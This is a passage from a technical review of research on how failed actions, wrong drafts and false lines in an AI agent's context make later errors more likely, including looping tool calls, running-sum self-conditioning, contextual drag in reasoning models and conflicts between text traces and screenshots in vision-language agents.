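With so few tasks, some of these differences are inconclusive. The ban clearly reduced repeats and deletion clearly increased them. The confidence interval for the description just includes zero, and the one for the instruction runs from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 12. The instruction is the only change that helped the model solve more tasks, 14 instead of 10, even though it had no clear effect on repetition. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this.

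The other remedies stopped loops but didn't solve any more tasks, because the model had other problems. In 18% of its actions it wrote prose, such as an announcement that it had canceled a meeting, when it should have called a tool. Blocking a repeated action also doesn't necessarily lead the model to a better one. In one example, the model tried to save a converted distance with a badly formed write_file call. Under the normal record, it wrote the same call five times. Under the ban on repeats, it wrote the call once and then kept adding pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. When a description replaced the call in the record, the model again wrote the same wrong call five times. It no longer had the call to copy, but it could still see the goal and the earlier steps that had led to the mistake.

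### Why deletion fails here when hiding the trace helped

The 80% for deletion is about as high as the figure can go, because only four of the five failures in a run of identical failures count as repeats. A failed call usually changes nothing in the office, so deleting the attempt restores the exact context that led to it. Greedy decoding gives the same output for the same input, so the model writes the same wrong call again.

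In the click experiment, hiding the trace raised the success rate. The difference is that a mouse move shows in the next screenshot as well as in the trace, so the model's input changes after a miss even when the trace is hidden. Gumaan concludes from the comparison that the context has to change after a failure, and that the change must not consist of the failed action. The new screenshot meets both conditions.

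Hiding the trace could therefore backfire in a browser whose screenshots leave out the cursor. If moving the mouse changed nothing else on the page, the agent's input would stay the same, and with greedy decoding it would repeat the move until it ran out of steps. Clicking an empty part of a page can cause the same problem. Many programs instead draw each token at random according to its probability, which gives a second attempt from the same context some chance of being different.

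Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives the opposite advice, that clearing the context before a retry is "always beneficial". This rests on a mathematical model in which a first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every attempt after a failure with a lower probability p₁, because the failure has contaminated the context. The chance of success within K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

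Yang fitted the formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. The fit gives a success rate of 0.761 for a fresh start (p₀) and 0.113 for each attempt that continues from a failure (p₁), so starting fresh looks far better than continuing.

But the formula has one free number and Yang fitted it to one result, so a close match was guaranteed. A simpler explanation for the low p₁ is that the tasks left after a first failure are the hard ones, and an agent would do badly on them with any context. In Yang's own data, one of the two agents that started each attempt afresh solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, while independent attempts with equal odds would have reached 86.7%. Yang attributes that shortfall to hard tasks, which could also explain much of the coding agent's shortfall. The fit therefore doesn't show that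 the old attempt caused the low p₁. Clearing the context may still help an agent that samples its output, but Yang did not test this.

Summaries avoid both problems, since they change the context without repeating the old text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested them in ordinary conversations with four models, the largest of them GPT-5.2, by replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary. Another model judged that the next reply was often as good as with the full text, and sometimes better. With the full text, models tended to rehash what they had written. In one example, the user asks for a different method of plotting data, and the model carries over a setting from its earlier code that creates a bug in the new version. But the summaries are also far shorter than the replies, so this comparison can't separate the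 effect of wording from the effect of length.

### Ten steps into a dead end

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) separates the effect of content from the effect of length. Its agents answer questions about small invented worlds by searching a set of short documents. One question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The correct route goes from the trials to a delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, who was also the curator, and finally to the laboratory she founded. Another trail of documents starts with the trials' organizing committee and never connects to the answer.

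Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its context with ten searches along the wrong route. The searches were in the format of the agent's own tool calls and included the results that the search tool would have returned. Xiao and Yu told the agent to continue from where it had left off and allowed it twelve more tool calls. They recorded whether it switched strategy, meaning that at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the correct route.

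An agent with ten useless steps in its context also has a longer context, so they built a neutral history for comparison. It has the same number of steps, the same number of results per search and a total length within 5% of the dead-end history, but its searches concern people and organizations in the same world that have nothing to do with either trail. A third condition has no history. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the shares of tasks on which the agent switches with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

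p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket is the effect of having a long history, and the second is the effect of that history leading to a dead end.

Length had almost no effect. All nine models switched on every task with no history, and eight still did with the neutral history. The ninth, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, fell to 87%. However, an agent that reached the correct route at any point in its twelve calls counted as switching, so the test would miss any harm from length that only delayed the switch.

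The dead-end content affected most models. Xiao and Yu count a difference as detected if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero and it remains significant in a test on the paired tasks after correction for testing several models.

| Model | Fall in switching, dead-end against neutral history (points) | 95% interval | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 55.3 to 70.1 | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 12.4 to 23.4 | Yes |
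| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 10.3 to 20.6 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 4.4 to 12.6 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 4.0 to 12.0 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 to 11.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 2.1 to 9.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 0.9 to 7.2 | Yes |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −1.9 to 1.9 | No |

These models are much more capable than Gumaan's, yet the effect still appears in eight of the nine. It is modest in most of them. Opus 5 still found the correct route on 85% of tasks, and the effect on GPT-5.6 Luna amounts to about seven tasks in 197. Qwen3-Next is the outlier. It left the dead end on fewer than a quarter of tasks, and two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop. Capability doesn't explain the differences between models very well, because Opus 5 lost more than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

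Besides recording a failure, the dead-end history differs from the neutral one because it is about the question. It therefore looks like progress, and an agent told to carry on has some reason to follow it further. The experiment shows that relevant but useless work holds agents back more than irrelevant work of the same length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exact wording as Gumaan's neutral reply does.

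### Whether it matters who wrote the record

People tend to stick with a failing plan more stubbornly if it was their own. To test whether models do the same, Xiao and Yu turned the ten steps into a short list and put it before the question. They described the list as work that "you have done so far" in one version and as notes from a previous assistant in the other.

None of the ten models tested switched detectably more or less often when the work was presented as someone else's rather than its own. Claude Fable 5 was included here but not in the previous comparison, where its safety filter blocked the made-up tool calls. Qwen3-Next had the largest gap. It switched 8.0 points less often when the work was presented as someone else's, the opposite of what attachment to its own work would produce, but the gap was not statistically significant. For eight of the ten models, the data were precise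 enough to rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction.

So the label made little difference, but the label is all that changed. The list stood in the user's message in both versions, and the agent had not done the work in either. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, changed the position of the text in the conversation and got a very different result. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will normally correct it. If the model's own answer begins that way, it may simply stop there. Tsui calls the shortfall a blind spot:

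blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering. Models trained to reason showed little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the error was in their own answer. Tsui attributes this difference to training data, because the examples that reasoning models learn from contain many mistakes followed by corrections, while ordinary examples of good answers contain almost none. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so most of the models could find the mistake when prompted to look for it.

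Tsui avoids calling this an effect of authorship. Moving the error also changes the model's task, from continuing an answer to replying to someone. A web agent's next step fits neither case exactly, because the agent starts a new turn with its own earlier turns above it. An agent might still check a false sentence about the cursor more carefully if the sentence came from a user. Xiao and Yu's result suggests only that telling the agent a user wrote it would not be enough.

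### From text to a screen

Gumaan's copying effect can't be the direct cause of the failures in the click task. An agent that copied its last action would move the cursor to (1165, 30) again, but Yakovleva and colleagues' agent usually went on to click. Copying could still affect the thought that the agent writes before each action, though no one has measured this. If the trace contains a sentence about moving the cursor to the link, the model may well write a similar one at the next step, which would naturally lead to a click.

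The dead-end experiment is a closer parallel because the harm there is also that the agent carries on with a plan. Its neutral history provides the control that the click experiment lacks, and the results are evidence against the idea that any extra text would have lowered the click rate as much. They don't settle the question for a VLM, because its text competes with an image for attention. A text-only agent can also quote text that corrects its mistake, whereas a VLM whose cursor is fifteen pixels to the left of a link has no such text to copy.

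The most promising remedy is also harder to apply on a screen. Gumaan's program could replace a failed call with a description because the tool had returned an error. A missed mouse move returns no error, so nothing would trigger the replacement. Something would first have to detect the miss from the screenshot, which the agent failed to do. The program could instead reduce every move, successful or not, to a neutral line such as "one earlier move, result not checked". That would keep a record of the step without implying that it succeeded, but neither experiment tested this with images.

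## How past errors in the context lead to new ones

In Gumaan's office experiment, a failed call in the context made the same call more likely. A past error can also lead to different errors. For example, a web agent that clicked in the wrong place on one page might be more likely to choose the wrong link on the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They measured it in a text task so simple that they could write the model's entire history themselves.

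### A running sum with made-up answers in the history

The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with the result. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The dictionary stays in the context and the user chooses the words, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge or planning.

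Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

That fall alone doesn't show that errors cause more errors, because a constant accuracy of about 0.955 per turn would also halve the share by turn 15. So the researchers also measured turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total, whether or not that total was right. If it wrongly replies 60 after "coach" and then −4 after "doubt", only the first reply counts as a mistake, because 60 − 64 is −4. Turn accuracy would stay level if the error rate were constant, but it declined steadily as the runs went on.

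The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with made-up ones in the same format, and chose what share of them were wrong. If a₁ is the accuracy at turn 1, and a₁₀₀(e) is the accuracy at turn 100 after a history with error rate e, then

a₁ − a₁₀₀(e) = [a₁ − a₁₀₀(0)] + [a₁₀₀(0) − a₁₀₀(e)]

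The first bracket measures the effect of length by comparing turn 1 with turn 100 after an error-free history, and the second measures the effect of errors by comparing two histories of the same length. Editing the history also avoids the problem with Yang's retry data, where the tasks with an earlier failure were harder than the others.

Both brackets were positive. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier reply was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. (The paper shows the accuracies in graphs, without listing the values.)

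Gumaan's copying term can't fully explain this, because the correct next total is usually a new number. Sinha and colleagues relate the effect to in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn a task from examples in their input. A history full of wrong totals in effect gives the model examples of bad addition, so it will most likely continue with more bad addition.

### Larger models and thinking models

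Length affected larger models less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors. This fits the in-context explanation, since larger models are generally better at continuing patterns in their input.

With thinking switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Thinking models write a long passage of reasoning before each answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to correct results.

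Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may push a model towards correct answers and away from the most likely continuation of its context. The software also removed the reasoning of past turns from the history, so the model could see its earlier totals but not how it had reached them. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer to those totals. The user's messages still contained every word so far, so a model could have worked out the sum from the beginning.

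Step-by-step reasoning alone did not stop past errors from leading to new ones. The researchers prompted Gemma3 models, which have no separate thinking mode, to reason step by step. These models stopped reasoning after a few turns unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. When the researchers filled the history with generated reasoning that contained errors, accuracy again fell as the error rate rose. The Gemma3 models had their earlier reasoning in the history, unlike the Qwen3 thinking models, and were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

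### Checking the last answer or dropping old ones

The behavioral guidance in the click experiment, which was to check the cursor, improved the agent's performance by at most one point. Sinha and colleagues similarly instructed the model to check its previous total at each turn, recalculate the whole sum if necessary, and only then add the new number.

The instruction to check raised accuracy in the early turns for the Gemma3 models with step-by-step reasoning. But the checks were so long that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the instruction. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes by making new arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. A web agent that often can't find its cursor can also get such checks wrong.

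Limiting the history worked better. The researchers kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model went without a mistake. This doesn't show whether removing past errors or shortening the context helped, because a short window does both. A short window also suits the running-sum task unusually well, since the model needs only the previous total and the new word to work out the answer. A web agent with such a window could lose a search query or a price that it needs later.

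Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning outside their own task by reading annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These figures show that agents often fail after repeated mistakes, but not how often the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, because the runs had no error-free versions for comparison.

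### When one wrong value persists

An agent can also go wrong for the rest of a task without making new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking switched off and include a running count of the records in each reply. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

Serval then added ten to the count in one of the model's past replies, shortly after step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The instructions had told the model to carry the count forward. Every later update was correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because each count was one higher than the last. A false line in a web agent's trace, such as a claim that the agent has already changed the language, could persist in the same way while each later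 step follows sensibly from it.

When each later message began with "last valid counter = N", where N was the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. In a harder test, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, and the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. No runs failed when Serval added the true count after the block, but 19 failed when it added neutral text of the same length instead.

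Giving the true count only once, after the first error, was less reliable. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never recovered, four recovered for good, and four recovered but later failed again. One recovered only briefly, and in the last the error came too late to judge whether the run would recover.

This reminder contains the correct value, whereas the guidance in the click experiment is an instruction to find it. A browser program normally couldn't supply an equivalent reminder that the cursor had missed, because it has no information about where the target is.

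Serval's data also contain a small check on self-conditioning. The model had to recognize codes that it had seen earlier in the ledger, and it failed more often after step 200. The error rate rose even among steps with no earlier error of any kind, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one of the two computers used. This suggests that past errors don't explain the whole rise, though five errors are too few for a firm conclusion. The later steps were also harder, because only they included codes seen long before.

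### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Each turn of the running sum requires a new answer, but an agent that retries a failed step has a full record of its attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how such a record affects reasoning models (also called thinking models). They found that a failed attempt in the context biases the next one toward errors with a similar structure, an effect they call contextual drag.

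The study tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, and one task each in graduate-level science, general knowledge, code reasoning and the number puzzle Game of 24. The three proprietary models took only the mathematics tests because of the cost. Each model attempted the problems first with no draft, then with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. Its instructions were to check each draft step by step, state whether it was correct, and write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

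The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so a model was often reading another model's mistake. The researchers kept only problems on which these three had produced at least two correct and two wrong answers. This left ten of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students. Each model attempted each problem 16 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models:

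| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| QwenR1-7B | 33.1 | 11.9 | 8.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost two-thirds of its correct answers. GPT-5 lost one correct answer in 160 attempts with one draft in the prompt. But its score fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 AIME problems, and from 91.1% to 84.8% on problems from another 2025 competition.

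The pattern in this small sample of ten problems also held on larger tests. On 653 Game of 24 puzzles, one wrong draft lowered the score of each of the eight open models by 20 to 43 points. The main exceptions were weak models on one of the mathematics sets. For example, Qwen3-8B improved from 21.9% with no draft to 27.0% with two wrong ones. The drafts came from stronger models, so they may have contained useful steps despite their wrong answers.

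The instruction to check the draft accounts for much of GPT-OSS-20B's fall on the AIME problems. With a wrong draft in the prompt, the model got 17.5% right when told to check it and 41.3% when Cheng and colleagues left that instruction out. But on the science questions, Nemotron-32B did better with the instruction (49.4%) than without it (39.4%). The researchers suggest that checking can reveal mistakes but also makes the response longer, which can lower accuracy.

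Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its answers, with its latest attempt in the prompt each time. Its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose.

### How closely the new answer follows the draft

The model might have scored lower simply because it had more text to deal with. To test whether the draft's particular mistake affected the new answer, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24.

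An answer to the puzzle can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each point where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Each change adds, removes or relabels a single point.

As an illustration, suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, which makes 10 instead of 24. The correct answer (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 is one change away from the draft, because only the last plus sign becomes a multiplication sign, while the equally correct 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 is three changes away.

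For each puzzle, the researchers measured how far the model's answers were from the wrong draft, both when the model had seen the draft and when it hadn't. The answers were closer to the draft when the model had seen it, even after the researchers removed the line in the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas.

Extra length alone wouldn't do this, so the draft's content affected the new answer. A closer answer isn't necessarily worse, as the example shows. The test also compares only the final expressions, so it doesn't show how the draft affected the reasoning that led to them.

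### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If the models had simply failed to notice the mistakes, telling them about the mistakes should have solved the problem. Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to state several times that the draft's answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. These are the percentages of correct answers with no draft, with an unlabeled wrong draft and with the labeled one:

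| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | Unlabeled | Labeled | Game of 24: no draft | Unlabeled | Labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |

The label helped in most of these cases, and on the Game of 24 it recovered most of the score GPT-OSS-20B had lost. But no model in the table scored as high as it had without a draft. On the AIME problems, the label made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B do worse. Answers to the Game of 24 were also closer to the labeled draft than answers written without a draft were.

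The general knowledge test was an exception. Nemotron-32B got 80.3% right with a labeled draft, compared with 67.2% with no draft. These questions are multiple choice, so the label rules out one option, which may explain the gain.

Cheng and colleagues then looked only at responses in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On the AIME problems, Nemotron-32B answered 93.3% of these correctly, a higher rate than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B answered only 28.5% correctly. GPT-OSS-20B's low score is more surprising because this selection should favor high scores, since a model that spots the mistake has probably understood the problem. Its main difficulty therefore can't have been failing to notice that the draft was wrong.

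In several tests, changing the draft worked better than labeling it. In one method, the model writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, keeps only the draft's steps that are correct and fit the strategy, and then solves the problem using what remains. On the Game of 24, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 43.4% to 79.4%, slightly higher than with no draft. On the code questions, the model scored only 62.9% with this method, well below the 75.8% it scored with no draft. The method at least doubles the computation and relies on the model to judge which steps are correct.

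### Why thinking helped in one experiment and not the other

Thinking removed the effect of past errors in the running-sum task, but Cheng and colleagues found a large effect in models that think. Both groups tested Qwen3 with thinking switched on, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. Reinforcement learning also doesn't protect models from past errors in general, since the same training didn't protect Qwen3-32B from a wrong draft.

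A more likely explanation is the kind of text that the earlier attempts left behind. Both groups removed the model's private thinking from past attempts. In the running sum, that left only a number, which gives a model little to build on. In the other experiment, it left the written solution, which usually includes an approach and intermediate results that a model can build on even when they are wrong. The Gemma3 result fits this explanation, because errors still did harm when the old reasoning stayed in the history.

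The tasks also gave the models different reasons to read the old text. The Qwen3 models could work out the running sum without their earlier totals, and they ignored those totals in their reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' prompt required the models to go through the draft. However, removing the instruction to check the draft didn't remove the drag, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

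Other differences make it hard to be sure. The running sum is easy for a thinking model, so errors in the history may do little damage, while Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose problems that models often get wrong. Their drafts were also in the user's message, while the wrong totals were in the model's own turns. Tsui's results suggest that models correct errors more readily in a user's message, so this difference should have made the drafts less harmful.

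Neither paper includes a direct test, which would give a thinking model either a running-sum history with wrong worked solutions or only the wrong final answer to a competition problem. The type of leftover text also doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-20B did so badly after it had correctly rejected a draft.

A web agent's trace combines features of both experiments. The agent moves on to new steps, as in the running sum, but a ReAct trace keeps its written thoughts, as a draft keeps its solution. In the language-link example, "I move the cursor to the link" is both a plan and a reason to think that part of the plan is complete. So the results with thinking models don't guarantee that a thinking agent would ignore the sentence. Some current agents also keep their private thinking from earlier steps, which both research groups removed.

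### Old replies in real conversations

Most of these experiments used histories that researchers had written or selected, but Huang and colleagues used 350 real conversations between people and chatbots. When they replaced past replies with one-sentence summaries, three of the four models gave responses at least as good as with the full text, and all four stayed on topic at least as well.

They also looked for what they call context pollution, in which an error or habit from an earlier reply carries over into a later one. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified GPT-5.2's replies and found context pollution in 104 of 729 turns, or about 14%. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck with its earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. In other cases it reused unsuitable code or repeated a false statement.

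To test whether length was responsible, Huang and colleagues took 96 of these cases and replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length. The classifier found no pollution in any of them. This is evidence against length as the cause, but the test was bound to favor that result because replacing the old replies also removed any false statements that could carry over. Some of the cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

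Removing the model's replies worked less well than summarizing them. Replacing every past reply with a placeholder lowered quality modestly in the main comparison. Showing the model only the user's latest message lowered it substantially. About 36% of user messages made sense on their own, but many others referred to something earlier in the conversation.

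## When the written history contradicts the screenshot

In the text experiments, both the false line in the history and the facts that contradicted it were text. A web agent has to compare a sentence about the cursor with an image of the cursor. This adds two possible causes of error that text-only experiments can't test. The model may favor text over images in general, or it may rely less on the image as the text gets longer.

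### Wrong text beside a clear picture

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, added a short text to questions about images and compared the answers of ten VLMs with and without it. The questions covered everyday photos, scanned documents, mathematics with diagrams, and the brand behind a web page. The added text supported the right answer, supported a wrong one, or was an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. A sentence before the text warned the model that it might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, first with no added text and then with the wrong text:

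| Model | Photos | Documents | Mathematics | Web page brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9, 68.2 | 87.0, 84.6 | 56.3, 49.3 | 90.2, 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4, 70.8 | 85.0, 73.6 | 58.9, 41.2 | 88.7, 89.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5, 50.8 | 90.5, 57.5 | 55.4, 28.9 | 89.7, 86.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3, 49.3 | 74.0, 38.4 | 44.9, 32.9 | 87.4, 41.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5, 28.7 | 53.6, 10.0 | 35.8, 19.7 | 78.6, 55.3 |

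Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text", but some models show it much more than others. LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost almost two-thirds of its correct answers on photos, while Claude Sonnet lost none.

The unrelated passages did little harm. Qwen2-VL-7B got 83.7% of the photo questions right with one in its input, less than two points below its score with no text, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score didn't change. Like Xiao and Yu's results with neutral histories, this suggests that the content of a trace matters more than its presence. But a trace may be harder to disregard than an unrelated encyclopedia passage, because it is always relevant to the task. Deng and colleagues also found that the more relevant a text was to the question, the more often the models' answers followed it, even when it didn't help answer the question.

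Instructions helped about as little as they did in the click task. In conflicts where Qwen2-VL-7B followed either the text or the image, it followed the text 16.8% of the time when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Telling it to focus on the image raised its accuracy on photos with wrong text from 50.8% to 54.8%, recovering 4 of the 35 points it had lost.

Deng and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. Developers usually build a VLM from a language model that has learned from far more text than images. Under certain assumptions, the upper bound on the VLM's error in image tasks rises with the share of text in its training data. But a higher bound doesn't determine whether a model will follow the text or the image when they disagree.

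### Preferences that change with the input

If VLMs had a fixed preference for text, they should show it whether the text comes before or after the image. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two passages that supported different answers, one as text and the other as an image of its text. They counted how often each model gave the answer supported by the text and how often it gave the one supported by the image, then repeated the test with the order reversed.

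One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, was also used in the click experiment. On one of the two datasets, when the image came first, it followed the image in about 40% of the conflicts in which it consistently followed one source. When the text came first, it followed the image in 83% of them. (Lee and colleagues report these results as −19% and +66%, which is the rate of following the image minus the rate of following the text, divided by their sum.) The preferred source changed with the order in eight of the 13 models on this dataset and in six on the other. In either order, the LLaVA models favored the text and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the image.

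Qwen2.5-VL-32B tended to favor whichever source came last. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite in Microsoft's Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when the text came first. Yakovleva and colleagues don't specify whether the screenshot comes before or after the trace. If each new screenshot were added to the end of the record, it would come after the trace, and based on Lee and colleagues' result, we would expect the model to favor the screenshot. The trace lowered the success rate anyway, so a preference for the latest input can't fully explain the model's behavior.

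Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, created conflicts on real web pages. Many agents receive a screenshot together with a text description of the page's elements, taken from its code. The researchers changed one value in that description and left the screenshot alone. For example, a control with the label "Reservations" on the screen became "Budget Truck" in the text. They then looked only at cases in which the model had read the label correctly from the screenshot by itself, and measured how often it switched to the false value when it received both:

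gap = (cases read correctly from the screenshot but answered from the text) / (all cases read correctly from the screenshot)

The gap was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.51 for GPT-5.4, 0.71 for Qwen3-VL-30B and 0.75 for InternVL3-8B. These models could see the correct label but still gave the wrong one. Deleting the false value from the description made the answer match the screenshot again far more often than deleting a random piece of the same size, so the description's length wasn't responsible. When one such error occurred at the first step of a live task with several steps, agents recovered at most 3% of the time. The agent in the click task recovered from a similar share of its missed moves, 1.9%.

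The result may not apply directly to a trace, for two reasons. A page's own description is usually accurate, so a model has some reason to rely on it. The effect was also strongest when the disputed item was text. The more capable models mostly followed the screenshot for icons and types of control, and a cursor's position is more like an icon than a label.

### How much each source contributes

A model can follow the text because it gives text more weight, or because the text is simply clearer than the picture. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the two. They gave four small VLMs questions with a text and an image that supported different answers, and measured the log-odds s, the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer. A positive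 s means that the model favors the text. Their model of this choice is

s = π₀ + β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V

Here π₀ is the log-odds when the model sees only the question. The evidence e_T is how much the text alone shifts the log-odds, and e_V is how much the image alone shifts them, which is usually negative. All three come from separate runs. Only the weights β_T and β_V are fitted, and they are the same for every question in a dataset. A ratio β_T/β_V above one means a bias toward text.

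To test the formula, Barua and colleagues blurred the images and replaced random words in the texts. They fitted the weights to cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted each model's choices when both were. The formula accounted for 80–86% of the variation in choices for three of the models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma3. A rule that the model follows whichever source makes it more confident did much worse. The weights still worked when the researchers switched to other kinds of damage, such as blacking out part of the image.

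When neither input was damaged, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, because it stated an answer that the model had to work out from the image. Qwen3.5-4B gave text about 0.6 times as much weight as images, but it still leaned toward the text on questions about real-world scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller relative of the model in the click task, gave text 1.1 to 1.4 times as much weight as images. So the same rule can produce a model that mostly follows text and one that mostly follows images, which would explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

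The formula can be applied to the missed move in the language-link example. Suppose that the two possible answers are "the cursor is on the link" and "the cursor is beside the link", and that the model has no initial preference. The trace contributes +2 in favor of the first answer. The numbers are invented, but they show how the outcome depends on the picture:

| Evidence from the screenshot | Weight of the image relative to the text | Log-odds | Probability of "on the link" |
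|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (position unclear) | 1 | +1 | 73% |
| −1 (position unclear) | 1.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| −3 (position clear) | 1 | −1 | 27% |

In the second row, the model follows the trace even though it gives the image more weight. An instruction to check the screen might increase that weight, but it wouldn't make a small arrow easier to see. This would explain why the behavioral guidance helped so little with a model that often couldn't find the cursor.

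### Attention to the image as the text grows

Another explanation is the length of the text. The attention weights a model uses to produce each token add up to one, so a longer context leaves less attention for each token on average. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning*, point out that if a model spread its attention evenly, an image of L tokens in a context of n tokens would receive L/n of it. An image of 1,500 tokens would get 75% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens, but only 30% after the model had written another 3,000 tokens.

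Real models spread their attention unevenly, but it does shift in this direction. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked attention in eight VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters as they reasoned about images. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Researchers often call this visual forgetting.

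The image can still influence the model when average attention to it across heads is low, because a single head may attend almost entirely to the few image tokens that matter. The model may also have taken what it needed from the image earlier. When it writes "the bar for May is the tallest", those words carry information from the image, and the model can use them instead of the image when it generates later tokens. The cause of a decline in attention can also be unclear. *GeoReason* (2026), a paper on outlining objects in satellite images, distinguishes between competition from the growing text and a drift in what the model is looking for as it reasons.

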